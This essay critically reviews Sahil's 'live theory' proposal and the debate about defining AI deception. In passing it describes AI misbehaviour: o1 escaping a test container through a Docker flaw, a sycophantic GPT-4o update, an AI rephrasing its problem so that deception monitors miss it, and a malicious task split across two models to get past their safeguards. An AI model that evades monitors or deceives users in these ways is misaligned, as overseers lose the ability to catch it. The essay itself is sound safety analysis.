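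This worked so well in physics that people extended it to factories, farms and finance, where it fit less well. They often improved the fit by changing the world, as when farmers planted a single crop across a whole region. The introduction compares this to having plastic surgery to fit a standard pair of trousers. New systems are expensive to build and start without users, so the largest ones keep growing. People can also improve their work within a system much more easily than they can improve the system itself. On this account, cheap AI would connect contributions of any form, so that a poem and an equation could both feed into an algorithm.

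This describes the trade-off convincingly but oversimplifies the history, because apprenticeship never went away. The introduction itself describes doctoral students learning intuitions from their supervisors. Changing the world to fit a standard is also sometimes the better choice. For example, standard sizes make screws easier to replace. Sahil gives no argument for the claim that there can be no abstract theory of health or fairness.

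The introduction's most appealing example is Albert Einstein's notebooks, which contained deep physics before the final equations of relativity, and which AI could have translated for everyone. In the winter of 1912–13, Einstein wrote down equations close to the final ones of general relativity, but he rejected them, published different ones that were wrong, and returned to the better approach in 1915. An AI that translated the notebook faithfully would have spread his rejection of the equations along with the insight. Physicists needed finished equations to calculate the orbit of Mercury and see which version was right.

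### Where the fixed structure goes

A theory-prompt may not remove any fixed structure. The prompt is a text that people copy, and the model that interprets it is a very large file of numbers, identical for everyone who uses that model. On this view, the shared formula has only moved from the page into the AI, where nobody can read it.

Sahil replies in a footnote that saying "it's parameters all the way down", or appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, is a mistake like saying that AI is just software. The thesis holds that a very simple idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and Sahil objects that it has little bearing on what matters or is relevant to someone. This answers one version of the objection, because a fixed model can produce the Lerner index for one person and the Banzhaf index for another, just as one alphabet can produce different books. But it doesn't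 resolve the problem of shared mistakes. If the model tends to treat power as a matter of money, that will affect the formalisms it writes for councils, families and schools, and each group will think it has a local theory. When the company updates the model, the same prompt may also produce a different definition from the one a colleague used last month.

Somebody therefore has to check the translation. A proof can show that a theorem follows from the definition the AI wrote, but not that the definition captures what the researcher meant. Human mathematicians have the same problem, but a whole field can spend years finding the odd cases for each definition. A definition made in milliseconds for three people gets no such scrutiny. Sahil mentions efforts to find new kinds of precision and reliability that would include more than proofs, but he doesn't describe a method. One obvious method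 would be a set of test cases, such as the council whose smallest party matters as much as its second largest. Any index of voting power that missed this would fail. To compare results, though, everyone would have to use the same cases, which would bring back some shared structure.

Live Conversational Threads is the prototype that comes closest to trying this out. Adiga built it so that people can mark a promising idea in a research conversation and later turn it into formalisms for particular uses. It displays the conversation's threads and how they relate. Adiga argues that ordinary theory generalizes by exclusion, keeping only what several contexts share. The tool is meant to generalize by inclusion, so that someone who studies the inside of a model and someone who tests its behaviour get different formalisms from one insight, each with the details that matter for that work. These formalisms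 might have only a family resemblance, with no single feature common to all of them.

People tried the tool at two retreats, one in Ooty, India, and one run by PIBBSS, and Adiga has released an early demo and the code. He expects the mathematical validity of its output to improve, and leaves to a colleague's separate project the question of whether a formalism suits its situation. He reports no measurements. The retreats show that the software exists and that researchers were willing to use it, but not whether speakers recognised their ideas in the formulas or whether anyone used the formulas to prove something.

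### After the proofs of 2026

The argument for live theory also assumes a short period in which AI becomes cheap and reliable but is only mildly creative. The two-part introduction makes a stronger assumption, that AI will translate well but be unable to produce revolutionary results. In mathematics, that period is over. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes two AI proofs from OpenAI. One shows that L = BPL, meaning that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. The other, released on October 6, 2026, settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which dates from 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the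 conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Sahil could reply that he allowed for this. He says that AI might become great at generating ideas, and reserves for living beings what he calls inspiration, a sense of what is worth doing. But then calling AI "mildly creative" no longer helps us predict what it can prove. The case for made-to-order theories still holds, because an AI that can invent a construction should be at least as useful for adapting one. His division of labour is harder to defend. He has people begin the work and AI do most of the rest, but here an AI supplied the new construction, which he would expect to come from a person.

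The Unique Games proof also came in the formal style that Sahil wants to move beyond. Aaronson reports that OpenAI released it with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed rules. This lets people trust an argument that no human wrote. An informal theory-prompt has no comparable check, and an AI that can surprise experts with a new construction can presumably also write a subtly wrong definition that they miss.

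Many mathematicians nevertheless share Sahil's feeling that proofs are not the goal of mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. An AI could help by explaining the Unique Games proof differently to a programmer and a geometer, and checking each explanation against the Lean version. People would then share the formal proof and get informal explanations tailored to them, which is the reverse of what Sahil proposes. They would still have to do some of the work themselves because, as Sahil says about calculus, nobody can do your exercises for you.

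## Deception and other safety concepts, and how readers responded

Sahil hopes to use theory-prompts mainly in AI safety. Researchers in that field worry about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or cause harm. Sahil's group, Groundless, doubts that a single formal definition of any of these terms will work for every system, and writes on its website that "no one can define a single formalism for 'deception'". Under live theory, an expert would write a theory-prompt about deception, and someone who knows a particular system would write an "application-prompt" describing it. An AI would then combine the two into a definition for that system.

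### How many definitions deception needs

Taken literally, the claim about deception is false. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, adopts a formal definition based on signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals. Roughly, a system deceives when it causes false beliefs in order to benefit itself.

The weaker claim that researchers haven't settled on one definition of deception is true. Smith and Chughtai (2025), who examine why deception detectors are so hard to test, discuss work that instead studies lying, where a model states something it believes to be false. A model can deceive without lying. Suppose you ask a shopping assistant whether people complain about a kettle, and it answers that nobody has complained this week, knowing that the complaints page was down. It has given you a false belief, which may lead you to buy the kettle. A model can also state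 falsehoods without deceiving anyone, as when it writes a villain's lines for a play.

Two definitions are still far fewer than one per system, and both apply to any chatbot. In February 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI brought about 25 researchers together in San Francisco to discuss detecting deception. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), participants wanted the target of each detection method specified, such as deceptive intent or statements the model knows are false. That would clear up much of the confusion without custom definitions.

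Sahil's deeper reason for wanting them is that words like "deceive" and "believe" may not carry over from people to AI. In a comment on o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, he wrote that calling it deceptive could mislead people as much as calling it aligned because it produced loving words. In one test, o1 had got around a security challenge by exploiting a flaw in Docker, the software meant to contain the exercise. Sahil pointed out that the challenge was explicitly about exploiting flaws, so the episode might be no evidence that the model wanted power. In another comment, he suggested labeling a model's "beliefs" separately in each context, because a model may do only some of the things that a person with the same belief would do.

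This is a useful warning against reading too much into one dramatic test. But people run safety tests to predict what a model will do in places they haven't tested. If "deception in the laboratory" and "deception at work" are concepts with nothing in common, a laboratory result can't help predict whether a model will deceive people at work.

### The assistant caught lying

The two-part introduction to live theory illustrates the idea with a well-intentioned developer who discovers that an AI assistant has been lying to its users. The usual remedy is to follow a recipe from the scientific literature, change how the assistant learns, and send the new version to everyone. In the live version, the developer gathers philosophy about deception, technical work on machine learning, and perhaps some biology about animals that mimic others, then combines these with their own thinking in an "update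 prompt". An AI adapts the prompt to each user's setting, then keeps monitoring and steering the assistant according to both the prompt and that user's preferences.

The usual remedy has obvious weaknesses. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter people. The fault spread to everybody who used the updated model, although OpenAI removed it when it had to roll the update back. Retraining can also backfire. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training a model against a lie detector makes it more honest only under certain conditions, and can otherwise teach it to evade the detector.

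The flattery episode doesn't favour the update prompt, however. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's "Spec", its written account of how models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had described the problem clearly and still released a sycophantic model. An update prompt is also a written description, so it would help only if the AI applying it followed it more faithfully than GPT-4o followed the Spec.

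That AI would also have to be more honest than the assistant it corrects. If the developer uses the same model for both jobs, a dishonest model will be supervising itself. The AI would also have to know which preferences to respect. A novelist who asks for encouragement may want to hear about a draft's strengths first, but the AI would still need to warn a patient who wants encouragement that two medicines are dangerous together. Many people like being flattered, so an AI that gave too much weight to their preferences could bring back the fault it was supposed to fix.

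Finally, failures may be harder to notice when each user gets a different fix. If the adaptation went wrong for 1% of a million users, 10,000 would still have an assistant that lies, possibly in 10,000 different ways, and each case might look like an isolated complaint. A bad central fix would affect all million, but testers could find it by examining one version. Variety has one advantage, which is that an assistant that learned to get around one user's fix wouldn't automatically get around the next. This requires the fixes to fail independently, which is doubtful if one model writes them all. A developer could keep much of the benefit of adaptation by sending everybody the same rule against creating false beliefs and letting AI adapt only the tone and the examples.

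### Dancing and saying yes

Sahil makes his general case against fixed principles in "The Logistics of Distribution of Meaning", which began as a response to an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. Researchers usually generalize an insight by removing its context until they have a law that holds everywhere. Sahil thinks they do this largely because attending to each case has taken too much effort. He calls context-independence "subtly tyrannical" because it makes everyone fit a frame that someone else chose in advance. He compares it to imposing one universal language on a society. His alternative is good translation, which would let local languages flourish and still let people talk to each other.

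Translation works less well when people later disagree about what they agreed to. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, which British officials and Māori chiefs signed in 1840, the chiefs give up sovereignty. The Māori text uses a word closer to "governorship", and New Zealanders still argue about the difference. If AI translated a safety rule for each company, a regulator could believe the rule banned deception while a shop believed the rule allowed its answer about the kettle.

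The post also asks readers to compare two ways of acting automatically. Someone who was "out of it" yesterday agreed to a request because their mouth just said yes. Someone else went dancing on Friday, and their body knew what to do without any anxious thoughts. The dancer was more attentive than usual, while the other person was barely present. Sahil doesn't explain the difference and invites readers to stay confused about it for a while. You could detect part of it by changing the situation. The dancer would adjust to different music, while the other person would keep saying yes whatever the request.

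Sahil fears that AI will make society's infrastructure more like the absent-minded person, a condition he calls "infrastructural numbness". He redescribes many of the dangers of AI as a lack of sensitivity. Unfairness is insensitivity to the differences between people, and death is an extreme case of insensitivity to the fact that you are alive. If you ask an AI to be more loving, it might just add heart emojis, because its use of the word isn't sensitive to what you mean by it. Sahil argues that as long as AI stays sensitive, people don't have to settle on a solution to alignment beforehand and can keep revising it as they learn. That would keep early mistakes from becoming permanent, but only while the AI allows those revisions, which is one of the things alignment researchers are trying to secure.

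Changing the music also tests only whether something responds to its surroundings. A pickpocket responds to every movement in a crowd, but not out of care for the people in it.

### The main exchange

One reader of the post found the ideas interesting but their connection to alignment vague. The reader asked whether misalignment is a lack of sensitivity rather than a difference in goals or values, since a misaligned superintelligence could be extremely sensitive to context and use that sensitivity for its own ends. The reader also wondered whether live theory was about choosing the right objective, with broad principles that AI adapts to each place, and did not address how to make an AI adopt particular values.

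Sahil agreed about the danger, and added that a personalised torture chamber is probably a lot worse than a standard one. But he explained that he uses "sensitivity" as people do when they call a friend sensitive. In this sense, you are sensitive to something when its meaningfulness moves you to "responsive caring action". An AI moved only by its own goals is therefore insensitive to yours. He also granted that giving existing systems more local information doesn't make them care.

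Sahil said that getting an AI to adopt values "very much is" the point of live theory. He conceded that the post contains very little about how to do it, but said the next couple of posts would start to build up to it. He wrote that there may be no single formal definition of sensitivity, but that near-future AI infrastructure might support a usable "live definition". People today, he said, can prepare that infrastructure for their future selves, who will understand the problem better.

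The reader accepted the definition but wanted another word, perhaps "adaptability", for responsiveness without care. The reader also objected that learning a concept differs from adopting a value, since someone can know exactly what you mean by "good" and still act against it. Sahil's replies in the thread don't address this.

The reader is right, and Sahil's answer mostly renames the problem. Once sensitivity includes care, a misaligned AI lacks sensitivity by definition, but this doesn't help anyone build an AI that has it. Researchers now have to ask how to make an AI sensitive instead of how to give it the right values, and they have no new method for either. The live definition makes this harder because an AI would have to write it. People would need an AI they could trust about what care means before they could use it to judge whether an AI cares.

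The exchange clarified that the cheap, attentive AI of Sahil's forecast would supply the adaptability, and that the care would have to come from somewhere else. The reader's more modest case for the project is easier to defend. Most people in AI safety didn't expect language models to arrive before superintelligence, so they have paid too little attention to how such models could fill in or adapt informal definitions. Working on this might improve the odds a little, even if it doesn't solve alignment.

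Another commenter had thought about Sahil's ideas for a while and found them inspiring, but wanted to hear "the vibes get cashed out more concretely" and asked what exactly sensitivity is. Sahil was also asked, in a further comment, for the core arguments in plainer form. He answered with the step-by-step version of his opening argument and acknowledged that it omits the relevance to risk, which he had left to a separate paper.

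### When the system changes underneath

That paper grew into a series of posts, *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* (2025), or MoSSAIC. Matt Farr, who posts as mfatt, wrote it with several colleagues and credits Sahil with the original ideas. A "substrate" is whatever a system runs on that researchers usually take for granted. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, mean something only within a particular architecture, which depends on an operating system and chips.

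Farr's main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a model by studying its internal parts. He argues that researchers are betting that these parts will stay much the same as AI improves, and that understanding them will still predict behaviour. Suppose they build a good detector for goals inside a model. A company then gives the model an external notebook and some tools, and the model's plans end up spread across the notebook. The detector still works on the model alone, but it misses what is in the notebook. New architectures, AI that designs its successors, and AI that modifies itself could make a detector obsolete in more drastic ways.

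Detectors could also miss deception. Farr uses a scenario by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, in which developers have trained an AI to shut down any thought leading towards deception. The AI restates its problem in abstract terms, which is a generally useful skill, and works on it in a form that the monitors don't recognise. Deception could also be spread over several systems, each doing a part that looks harmless. Farr cites an experiment in which Jones and colleagues obtained insecure code from two models without either having to break its own rules. They gave the hard but innocent parts of the task to a well-protected model and the simple, malicious parts to a weaker one.

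These are good reasons to expect detectors to fail when systems change, and participants at the FAR.AI workshop shared the concern. They almost unanimously supported documenting what would have to change for a method to stop working, including new architectures and new settings. But Farr's examples give less support to redefining deception. In each of them, readers can tell that the system is deceiving or misbehaving even though the detector misses it, so readers must be using a concept that still applies after the change. The survey's definition comes from biology and already covers creatures with very different nervous systems, so engineers could keep it and rebuild only the detector.

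Farr's solution is live theory, in which researchers would use AI to adapt their insights as quickly as a dangerous AI could adapt to evade people. But matching the AI's speed isn't enough, because the AI needs only one gap and researchers have to check every new definition. Checking is already hard, and Smith and Chughtai doubt that anyone can test whether detectors generalise to strategic deception without examples that researchers are reasonably confident are genuine. If each system had its own definition, researchers would need separate examples for each one too.

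### Demski's explanation

Abram Demski wrote *What, if not agency?* (September 2025) because he kept meeting people who had tried to understand Sahil and given up. Sahil looked it over, but Demski warned that it lies somewhere between their two views and that perhaps nobody endorses all of it.

Demski takes from Sahil the idea that technology does more than automate. Photography automates part of painting, but painting didn't automate any earlier activity. It gave people a medium in which they could easily put any colour anywhere. Demski wants AI to be more like paint, and contrasts an aligned agent, which is like a robot superhero who fixes everything, with a "co-agent", which is like a robotic suit you wear to become the superhero yourself.

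Demski also gives a clearer account of care than the Logistics post does. In his example, your immune system attacks an infection before you notice anything. Then you might take medicine, your family might help, and doctors might step in if it gets worse. He suggests that AI should strengthen such networks of care, and describes all AI risks as risks of indifference, in which some part of the network fails to respond. He also makes explicit the reader's point about superintelligence, that an AI might know human values perfectly and not care. A commenter objected that incompetence doesn't fit this description of risk, and a doctor who cares deeply can indeed prescribe the wrong drug.

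Demski acknowledges that the plan makes sense only if AI systems don't decide to betray people in the next few years, since otherwise they could deliberately write subtly wrong definitions. Sahil expects they won't, because he thinks real self-protection is hard to acquire. The abstract for his unpublished post on risk uses the phrase "corrigibility of relevance", presumably meaning that people should be able to correct an AI's sense of what matters. Groundless likewise expects AI to have problems such as akrasia, which means failing to do what you know you should.

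Demski reconstructs the argument with a thought experiment in which someone copies your mind into a computer with a simulated bedroom. When the copy thinks of its bed, does it mean the real one or the simulated one? The copy would also try to keep its simulated body at a healthy temperature while the actual processor overheated. Living things care for the material they are made of, and in Sahil's view this care doesn't transfer with the computation. So even a superintelligent AI might be like a person who feels no pain and who knows how to avoid injury but isn't motivated to do it.

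Demski doubts this part most. He thinks somebody could tell the copy where it is and correct its references with a little work. He also questions the comparison, since people who feel no pain may get hurt simply because they don't know something is wrong. One commenter suggested training an AI on signals such as processor temperature and battery health, so that it would act to protect them. An AI that wanted to keep running would have help anyway, since the company that owns the computers already pays people to cool and repair them. Another commenter noted that an AI could neglect itself and still pursue its other goals ruthlessly.

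A LessWrong moderator curated the essay, recommending it to the site's readers, but remained confused about how co-agency would work as AI gets more capable. The moderator liked the idea of tools that empower people, but admitted that in many places "I (viscerally) really want the AI to do the stuff for me." Others asked "who is Sahil?", and one of them pointed out that the latest post in his sequence was seven months old. A reader who had tried several times to engage with live theory found it "intriguing, suspicious, and frustratingly mysterious" and was very happy to have Demski's version. Another commenter was surprised by the claim that formalizing informal ideas will stop being the hard part of alignment, considered it crucial, and asked for the best arguments "beyond 'read all of Sahil's work'".

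### Later work by Groundless

Most of what Groundless has published since then develops the risk argument or records conversations. The first MoSSAIC post appeared in November 2025 and is listed with 24 points in the links under Demski's essay. By April 2026, Groundless had reported that the ILIAD conference had accepted the longer paper and that BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, had added it to its technical course.

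A later round of AI Safety Camp produced a follow-up series on substrates. PulseAugur's *AI safety research proposes formal framework for computational substrates* lists two posts from the series, "Substrate-Sensitivity" by mfatt and "Substrate: Formalism" by Vardhan. A formalism is an odd choice for a group that distrusts fixed ones, although the warnings about substrates would be easier to test with a precise account of what substrates are.

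The site also has eight recorded conversations between Sahil and Demski, each about two hours long. In "Sim-o-phone" they imagine phoning someone inside a simulation to tell them where they are. Sahil argues that the person would have trouble taking this in because they are distracted by the world they already live in. According to the site's summary, Demski remains unconvinced.
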